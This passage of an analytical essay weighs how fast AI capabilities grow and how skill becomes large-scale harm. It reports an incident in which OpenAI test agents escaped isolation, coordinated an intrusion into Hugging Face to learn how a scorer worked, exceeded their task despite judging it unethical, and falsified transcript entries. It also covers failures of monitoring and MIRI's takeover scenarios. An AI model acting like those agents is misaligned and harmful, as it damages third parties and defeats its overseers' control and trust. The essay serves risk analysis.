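| Mathematics | Best reachable with given computing power | Unknown, but not small | Yes, for formal proofs | Minutes to days | No | 5% to 98% on one test in 14 months |
| Network intrusion | Best reachable against particular defences | Unknown | Yes | Hours | Yes, and defenders can change the network | About 5 months from an easy simulated network to a hardened one |
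| Forecasting | Irreducible error | Unknown, perhaps small | Yes, but late | Days to years | Rarely | Roughly level with the best people in 2026 |
| Persuasion | Largest possible change of mind, unknown | Clear at first, small after months | Only through surveys or donations | About 15 minutes | Not in the experiments | Ahead of experts by 2026 |
| Biology and chemistry | Experimental accuracy for protein shapes, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Yes, but slow | Days to years | Rarely | 2 years for protein shapes, slower elsewhere |
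| AI research | Best reachable with given computing power | Probably large | For speed and scores, not for judgement | Minutes to months | No | Pace of progress roughly doubled at one company |

### What the fast cases share

The fastest gains came where a system could try something, find out within hours whether it had worked, and try again without waiting for anyone else. Games, formal proofs, simulated networks and the AI research task of making code run faster all allow this, while work that depends on growing cells or waiting for an election does not.

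Good feedback alone did not make progress fast. Chess programs had good feedback from the start, but they took half a century to surpass the best human players. AlphaZero reached that level in hours, with a better learning method and far more hardware. So feedback and quick trials affect how fast a working method improves, but they are little help in predicting when someone will find one.

AI did well in protein structure and forecasting even though each new result in these areas takes a long time to arrive. People had already done much of the slow work. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and forecasting bots draw on general models and on news that reporters have gathered. An area with slow experiments can therefore still see a quick gain if enough past results are available.

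AI systems progressed quickly in games even though opponents adapt, and in self-play they learn from the opponent. The intrusion tests had no human defenders, so they do not measure how much a good security team would slow an attacker. The table's eight rows are too few to separate the causes, especially as clear feedback and quick trials usually occur together.

### A model of ability and waiting

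Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to separate the effect of ability from the effect of slow trials. In the model of Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, an agent tests ideas one at a time. Its skill is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

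β + (1 − β)r.

An agent of skill 0.9 therefore finds the next useful idea

M = (0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

times as fast as an agent of skill 0.1, provided that every test takes the same time. When half the ideas are useful, M is only 1.7, because even a careless agent soon picks a good one. When a tenth are useful it is 4.8, and as r approaches zero it approaches 9.

Luuk then simulated agents looking for useful discoveries among 100 candidates mixed with 900 worthless ideas. The agents could test some candidates only after confirming others. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. The table gives the average time to finish.

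| | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.9 | Skill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital area | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Physical area | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |

Even a flawless agent takes about 96 times as long in the physical area as in the digital one. That mostly comes from the hundredfold difference in test time that Luuk put in, although he also made the physical search more complicated. A more interesting result is that the weak agent in the digital area finishes in a tenth of the time the flawless agent needs in the physical one.

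Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who predicts a sudden takeoff through physical inventions. Greater ability speeds up progress only a little where most ideas work, and although it helps a great deal where few do, the necessary tests still take time. He accepts that digital areas can escape this dilemma, because ideas that work can be hard to find there but quick to test.

He also added required approvals, such as a second person's signature, at ten points in the digital search. The agent with skill 0.9 then took 4.9 times as long, and the agent with skill 0.1 took 1.6 times as long. The approvals added slightly less time in absolute terms for the more skilled agent, but it had been wasting so little time that the approvals made up most of its total time.

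### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of nine follows from the choice of scale. M cannot exceed the ratio of the two skills, and no skill can exceed 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as fast as an agent of skill 0.1. If human scientists belong at 0.01, the ceiling is 100. Luuk also ran an agent of skill 0.009, and the agent of skill 0.9 finished 55 times as fast in the physical area. Nobody has measured where people belong on this scale, so the model cannot be used to predict how far AI could outpace them.

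Skill in the model also means only choosing well from a given list. A better scientist might think of an idea that isn't on the list, or infer from one failure that fifty similar ideas will fail too. Luuk replies that extra cleverness would add little, since even a flawless agent is at most 12% faster than one of skill 0.9. But that agent is flawless only at picking the next test, so the comparison cannot rule out gains from other abilities.

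The most important assumption in Luuk's simulation is that no agent can make a test faster. A more capable agent might design a better instrument or find a quick substitute for a slow measurement. Luuk answers that somebody must first validate the new method at the old speed. He concedes that later tests could then be much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

The simulated agents also never run two tests at once. The flawless agent finishes the physical search after about nine tests in a row. If no more than three tests depended on one another, an agent that ran the rest in parallel could finish in about 300 units instead of 902. Luuk points out that parallel work needs more resources and permissions, and does not shorten the wait for any single result. He notes that in drug discovery, making a molecule takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, clinical trials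 take years and long-term observation takes decades.

The model is therefore most convincing for work in which slow experiments depend on one another. It applies less well where an AI system can learn from existing results, as AlphaFold did, or where one large batch of experiments could answer most of the questions.

### How a test can fall suddenly

Some of the apparent speed in mathematics and network intrusion may come from the tests, because a score can rise sharply while the underlying ability grows steadily. The size of this effect can be roughly calculated from METR's time horizons, but METR did not do this calculation, and it rests on assumptions that nobody has checked.

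On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 27 minutes at an 80% success rate and 289 minutes at 50%. Suppose that its chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, in the logarithm of task length. Then

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons give a b of about 0.58. With that value, the tasks on which the model succeeds 10% of the time are about 1,800 times as long as those on which it succeeds 90% of the time. That is a range of about 11 doublings.

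If newer models have the same curve with a larger horizon H, the horizon must double 11 times before the success rate on a task of fixed length rises from 10% to 90%. At AISI's estimate of 4.2 months per doubling for these tasks, this would take nearly four years.

However, two tasks in METR's suite that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, which spreads the successes out. Tasks in a more uniform test are closer in difficulty. If the rise from 10% to 90% needed only three doublings there, it would take about a year, with no change in the pace of progress. FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems were all extremely hard, which could explain how the test went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months.

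Models improved on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, too fast for steady progress to explain. Only about two months separated the model that always failed from the one that succeeded in every run it completed, which is half the time the horizon takes to double. By the earlier formula for a chain of steps, going from 10% to 90% success requires mistakes to become about 22 times as rare, whatever the length of the chain. If mistakes halve each time the horizon doubles, that takes about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half.

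The newer model was probably well ahead of the trend. The same two models solved 15% and 38% of the challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber test. If that test had as shallow a curve as METR's suite, the difference would amount to about three doublings, which would also raise the success rate on a chain of steps from 10% to 75%. The gradual rise on FrontierCyber and the abrupt one on Zero Energy could therefore come from much the same gain in ability, but that gain would be about a year's normal progress in two months.

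### Do language models resemble game programs?

AlphaZero learned only from its own games, while a language model starts by learning to predict what people have written. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that almost all of a language model's power comes from this imitation. He says it makes the model useful quickly but naturally limits it to existing human knowledge. A program like AlphaZero has to learn from scratch, but once it matches a skilled person, it needs little more work to become strongly superhuman. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* likewise argues that a model trained on human writing can become extremely good at simulating people without being able to simulate anyone more capable than they are.

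Byrnes is still worried because he expects somebody to discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain. He thinks it could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within one training run. He also thinks human-level ability might need no more computing power than a single gaming graphics chip provides. In his scenario, the rise is sharp even without recursive self-improvement.

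Byrnes's main evidence is that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design, which evolved for life on the savannah. The brain proves that a very general and efficient learning method exists, but it doesn't show when anyone will work that method out, or how much effort it would take to turn a weak version into a strong one. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential.

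Existing human knowledge also looks less like a firm limit on language models than it did when he wrote. Developers now train models on proofs and programs that have passed a check, which rewards whatever works, even if no person has done it before. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931 is hard to reconcile with such a limit. Even a model that only imitated people could outdo any individual, since nobody has read everything people have written.

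Byrnes would not count proving a theorem as general ability. One of his standards is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, and none of the results in the seven areas comes close to that.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, gave a different reason for doubt in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He saw "no signs" that language models were following AlphaGo's path. AlphaGo only had to master the game it trained on, whereas research and software development are open-ended and rarely produce a training signal as clear as winning or losing a game. He also wrote that models quickly do well on new tests because AI companies treat published tests as targets and pay up to millions of dollars for training data that looks practically identical to them.

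Later results support his explanation of the tests. It implies that scores can rise much faster than general ability, and GPT-6 Astra's scores of 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems fit that. There is less support for his comparison with AlphaGo. No company could buy worked solutions to a conjecture that nobody had settled, and AISI built Zero Energy without planting a route that a model might recognise. Language models have started to do what AlphaGo did in Go, at least in formal proof.

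Lambert's doubts about AI research have more support, since the research papers that agents wrote on their own were clearly rejected. He was criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI makes AI research up to 100 times as fast within a few years. A reader replied below Lambert's post that the scenario already treats messy research as difficult. The scenario assumes about five years of work at ordinary human speed between automating the coding and automating the rest of the research. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long the messy research would take.

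### S-curves and hard problems

A more general objection is that no exponential growth lasts. Bacteria, for example, multiply only until they reach the edge of the dish. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* lists five things that AI could run short of: computing power, better algorithms, training data, experimental results and predictable events. A shortage of any one would slow the growth, turning the exponential into an S-curve. According to the essay, this would probably happen when AI reaches our level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten.

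Growth must almost certainly level off, but the early part of an S-curve gives very little information about where. In logistic growth towards a limit L, the relative growth rate of a quantity x is proportional to 1 − x/L. A system at 1% of its limit therefore grows at 99% of the full relative rate, and a system at 0.1% grows at 99.9%. Nobody could distinguish the two from a noisy series of test scores, even though the second has ten times as far to grow. A reader of the essay accepted the S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability.

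The shortage of data is the essay's best reason for expecting progress to slow near human level, because a system cannot learn from books what nobody has discovered. The shortage is a serious constraint in fields where new facts come from slow experiments. It is a weaker one in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check a model's attempts and so produce new training data. The essay makes this exception for games.

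Other critics cite computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam suggested that the effort of designing an intelligence might grow with the square of the intelligence wanted. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design only something √2, or 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* finds this absurd as stated, since the AI could copy itself and get 100%. But the ability to copy itself doesn't rule out diminishing returns. If each extra step in a search doubles the computation needed, a computer 1,000 times as fast gets only ten steps further.

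The essay's main answer is that useful work seldom requires perfect solutions to the hardest cases. The difficulty of finding the shortest route through many cities can explode, yet programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Go is also computationally hard, but machines surpassed people at it without having to play perfectly. A good rule of thumb can also slow the growth in computation. If it cuts that growth from a factor of 2 per step to 1.5, the computation once needed for 40 steps is enough for 68.

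According to the essay, small advantages can also accumulate. A chess program with a 94% chance of winning each game against Magnus Carlsen would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time, ignoring draws. But an advantage accumulates only if it lasts or comes up repeatedly. Most of AI's lead in persuasion, for example, had disappeared when researchers contacted the same people months later.

Einstein's achievements are a popular example of a small edge with huge effects. A reader of *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* offered another explanation. Evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so a slight change in one brain could bring a large improvement. Developers already tune AI models for abstract reasoning, so a lucky adjustment would improve them less. The reader was not sure which explanation was better.

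### Sudden jumps in older technologies

History gives a rough idea of how often technology jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit weight of explosive.

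Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump that large and clear. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats this figure as a rough upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those held up when checked more closely, as its author assumed, the share would be 8%. By either estimate, large jumps are uncommon but happen too often to dismiss.

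Both AI trends in the survey were smooth. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Nor did accuracy in recognising images when AlexNet, a neural network, won the main contest in 2012, though that trend covered only two years. The survey is older than nearly all the results in the table at the start of this section, and two trends are weak evidence for predicting AI.

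*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that several of the jumps came from gradual progress that didn't affect the record until it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range steadily for sixteen years, but they had no effect on the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. A test that counts only complete break-ins hides partial progress in the same way.

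Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a sudden success is a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

Some jumps were predictable. An unpowered missile can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at roughly 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aeroplane in the 1950s. Anyone who had plotted the speed of rockets could have foreseen that the record for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as rockets reached that speed, as it did in 1957. People who want warning of the next jump in AI can similarly track the abilities a task requires before any system completes it. This doesn't guarantee a good forecast, as AISI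 found with Zero Energy.

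## From mastery of a task to large-scale harm

The chess program Stockfish is harmless because it can only move chess pieces, but it already has some of the traits besides skill that a dangerous system would need. Many copies run on phones and computers, each picks a move faster than a person can, and its calculations give no weight to anything outside the game.

### What skill needs before it does great harm

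Claim 4 is that a system near the limit can do great harm before others can respond. For that to happen, skill has to come together with four other things:

- an aim that leads to harm, either because a person supplies one or because developers specify a goal badly
- access to real systems, such as computer networks, bank accounts or laboratories
- many copies working at the same time
- a response that is slower than the attack

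Without a harmful aim and access, skill does no damage. The number of copies and the speed of the response largely determine how much damage there is. Suppose that an attacker targets n organisations, gets into each with probability p, and costs each victim r dollars an hour until somebody stops the attack after t hours. The expected damage is

n × p × r × t.

Suppose an attacker targets 100 organisations, succeeds against 20% of them, and causes $10,000 of damage an hour for 50 hours in each successful attack. The total damage would be $10 million. An attacker who succeeded every time would cause $50 million. An attacker with the original 20% success rate but enough copies to target 10,000 organisations would cause $1 billion. If defenders then stopped each of those attacks in 5 hours instead of 50, the damage would fall to $100 million.

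In reality these quantities affect each other. A better attacker may do more damage per hour or stay hidden for longer, and later victims can learn from earlier ones. But adding copies is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000, which is too little to hire a thousand skilled intruders.

Most other task areas lack at least one of the four conditions. A program that proves theorems has no access to anything it could damage. An AI system could try to persuade millions of people at once, but most of the measured effect of AI persuasion faded within months. A biological attack could do far more harm than a network intrusion, but it requires materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. Network intrusion is the area where all four conditions have already occurred together, in an incident that nobody intended.

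### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the test with some safeguards off so that the results would show the models' full ability. Each attempt used an agent, a copy of a model that works through a task by itself with tools such as a command line. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Some of them got around these controls and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

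Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on their shared message board quickly joined in.

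The agents also divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that started with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the group's results, even if it ran for a long time. Most tests of dangerous skills, including Zero Energy, measure one agent at a time, so they may understate what a large group can do. About 95% of the attackers ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes in its technical report as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which failed Zero Energy every time. The attack therefore did not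 require the skill that GPT-6 Astra showed two months later.

### What the agents were after

The agents appear to have been trying to get a passing score. Many ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved in the way the instructions require. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the answers. But they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden method.

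The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, according to Wijk and colleagues. Early accounts, such as that of Fortune (2026), said they were looking for the answers. Under either explanation, they broke in to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' goal was only one cause of the attack. Their instructions limited them to one specified vulnerability, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because the research would be useful to other agents. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, which are useful qualities in an assistant. Given an impossible task and a way to talk to each other, the agents persisted and collaborated in an attack that OpenAI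 had never asked for.

This account of the agents' motives warrants caution. The investigators had six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small experiments on how to fool the scorer. The most important question for claim 4 is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and that was outside the inquiry's scope.

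### Damage and discovery

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrative control over parts of its computing systems. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached the live product. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

This was a serious breach for one company, but it fell far short of the severe harm to humanity that Shah and colleagues worry about. The outcome depended a lot on the agents' goals. An attacker intent on sabotage might have used the same access to destroy data or tamper with software that other people rely on.

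The timeline comes from OpenAI's report, except for the date on which Hugging Face cut off access, which is from Dubach.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a shared message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they decide not to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI discovers that they control it and takes it offline |
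| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with Hugging Face and stops the test |
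| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents gained administrative access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running commands on a single Hugging Face server. Hugging Face took about two days to shut them out, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that the attackers were its own agents. The agents would have had more than a day to do damage if that had been their goal.

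OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts in time, but the people who investigated them did not grasp how serious the activity was, so better detection alone would not have closed that gap. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack, although it bases this on its own tests after the event.

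Hugging Face's response is more encouraging. The company caught and contained the attack before anyone told it where the agents came from, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Still, the attack was fast enough to reach the company's private data before the defenders stopped it.

### Attacks on governments and companies

Criminals and hostile states already have harmful aims, and more of them seem to have been using AI since September 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since then. Many of the attackers use software that security testers designed to check their clients' networks. The software directs a group of AI agents, often running on cheap open-weight models, to probe a target.

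The NCSC stresses that these attacks succeed through familiar mistakes, such as default passwords, rather than new weaknesses. AI makes them faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper. One security firm has found such software on 8,105 internet hosts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, though some of those hosts may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

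ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports the clearest example of scale. According to the security company CrowdStrike, Vapor Panda, a group with links to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. That is about 18 a day. "Support" could mean anything from writing deceptive emails to carrying out whole attacks, and the figure doesn't show how many of the targets the group got into.

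Much less is public about the best-known attack of the autumn. On 26 November Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected someone trying to get into its systems. The prime minister told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said the government was confirming an AI-enabled attack. According to Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026), his office said only that the evidence "suggested" AI. Nobody has explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack by itself. Canada's government made a similar statement about its own networks the same day, and KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) notes that neither government has shown its evidence.

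Pylas (2026) reports in *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that the department kept paying pensions and benefits and found no sign that the attackers had obtained personal information. Much of the visible disruption came from the department's decision to take services offline as a precaution, and many claimants still could not use them on the fifth day. Because a fast response can itself disrupt services, people are reluctant to shut systems down in response to an early alert.

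We can learn little from these cases about systems near the limit of a task area, because the attackers mostly used ordinary models to exploit ordinary mistakes. In that respect the cases resemble the hypothetical worm, which was written by a program only as good as a competent programmer. They show that AI can increase the number of attacks without making them more skilful. It is too early to say how much the total harm has grown. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, but that year ended just before the rise the NCSC describes.

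### How much time defenders get

OpenAI rates the risk from its models' cyber skills, and its ratings give a rough measure of how fast the danger is growing. It first treated a model as "High" in February 2026. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", a level that no earlier model had reached. A model counts as Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
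- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

An organisation that started preparing at the High rating had about seven months before the next one. Many organisations could not have replaced an old computer system in that time, although they could have disconnected it from the internet.

The ratings are a company's judgement of its own products, and they make a gradual rise in ability look like a sudden jump. Outside testers did not fully agree with the second rating. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", while OpenAI reported that the model had broken out of a protected browser and taken control of the computer running it. The speed of the change is harder to dispute, because AISI's tests also show a large gain between April and September.

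Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. During that time, defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. AISI estimates that the gap for cyber skills has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder.

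GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. If the gap stays between four and seven months, open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because AISI measured the gap on earlier models and easier tests, and the companies that release open-weight models could hold back the most dangerous ones.

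Some attackers will not have to wait that long. The NCSC says they already buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Those models still have safeguards, but AISI has found ways round the biological safeguards of every system it tested. Safeguards therefore probably delay determined attackers more than they stop them.

### Pauses and releases

Developers can give defenders more time by slowing down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and network access controls. It delayed some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, until 28 August.

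OpenAI also tested whether its models would repeat the behaviour. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in an environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about, but a model that has learned not to cheat in that setting may still misbehave in another.

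OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September but limited its most advanced cyber skills to selected testers. Later that month OpenAI announced another pause in training its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. In internal tests that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). So good behaviour in one version did not guarantee that the next would behave well.

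OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after that report. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says the public version has stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested and that wider access requires an extra security review.

The pauses show that a company will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons. They gave defenders weeks, but replacing old systems takes months or years. The pauses may have helped more with fixing OpenAI's own controls, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

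### Could one fast gain outrun every defence?

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI fear a system so far ahead of people and other AI that no defence would stop it. It would hide its aims until it was strong enough to win, so people would have no failed first attempt by the system to learn from. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

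The incident supports this fear in some ways. The attackers ran a model that outsiders did not know existed, so no defender could have tested its own network against it. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, although in the cases the investigators saw, they meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. One large gain also came quickly, in the about two months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

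But a quick gain outruns every defence only if the leading system gets far ahead of everyone else's, and so far the leaders have stayed close together. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI both made unusually large jumps in cyber skill in April 2026. AISI's estimates give a rough idea of the gap between leaders and followers. If the length of the cyber tasks a model can do doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 5.5 months means that the leader can do tasks

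2^(5.5/4.7) ≈ 2.3

times as long. That is a real advantage, but it is not overwhelming, especially since a defender can compensate by disconnecting machines or watching them more closely.

The leader's advantage would grow if AI research sped up. If the doubling time halved and followers stayed 5.5 months behind, the leader's AI could complete tasks about five times as long as theirs could. This is possible, since METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, though the followers might speed up too. A company would need a much larger acceleration, or a new method that nobody else could quickly copy, to get the kind of lead that MIRI fears.

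The system would also need an aim that conflicts with people's aims, and many copies of it would have to pursue that aim consistently. The Hugging Face agents pursued a shared project for days, but they did not always coordinate well, and activity fell sharply once the agents directing the attack reached the end of their runs. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they sought power for its own sake. This case is weak evidence about a more capable system, which might coordinate better and for longer.

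### Adoption, access and equal defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harm to stay limited for more ordinary reasons. They think what an AI system can do in a test matters less than the power people give it. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences, and they can restrict what each system can access. Defenders can also use the same AI as attackers.

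Slow adoption protects people from some accidents, because an AI system cannot mismanage a power station that does not use it. It offers little protection against intruders, who can use AI even if their targets do not. Criminals also face no procurement rules or safety reviews. If hospitals and ministries take years to adopt AI for defence while attackers need only weeks to adopt it for attack, slow adoption increases the attackers' advantage. The rise in attacks since September fits this pattern, although one autumn is a short period to judge from.

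Limits on access are a better defence, but people have to maintain them. OpenAI knew that its agents were good at breaking into systems and tried to isolate them, but failed to contain them. The agents then got into Hugging Face partly with login details that its users had left exposed on the public internet. Limits also worked in places, as some of the agents' attempts to get further into Hugging Face failed, and its staff ended the attack by cutting off access. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a single barrier around an AI system than against having several independent ones, which OpenAI now says it wants.

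Whether the argument about equal defenders holds depends on the defender. A large software company can get early access to the best models and has staff who can act on what the models find. The NCSC plans a "Cyber Shield" that would use advanced AI to detect and respond to attacks across Britain, according to FutureScot. The agency expects AI to eventually become the best defence against automated attacks, but warns that such programmes will take time to mature. It tells organisations to concentrate on basic protections until then.

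Even a defender with the same AI has to make decisions that an attacker does not. An attacker can try something, fail and try again, while a defender who shuts down a service by mistake may stop people from claiming their benefits. AI can shorten the time between an intrusion and an alert to seconds, but OpenAI received its first alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began and decided to let the test continue. Defenders could save time by agreeing in advance who may shut down which systems, and on what evidence. Security advisers quoted by ITPro recommend rehearsing this, and it doesn't require better AI than organisations already have.
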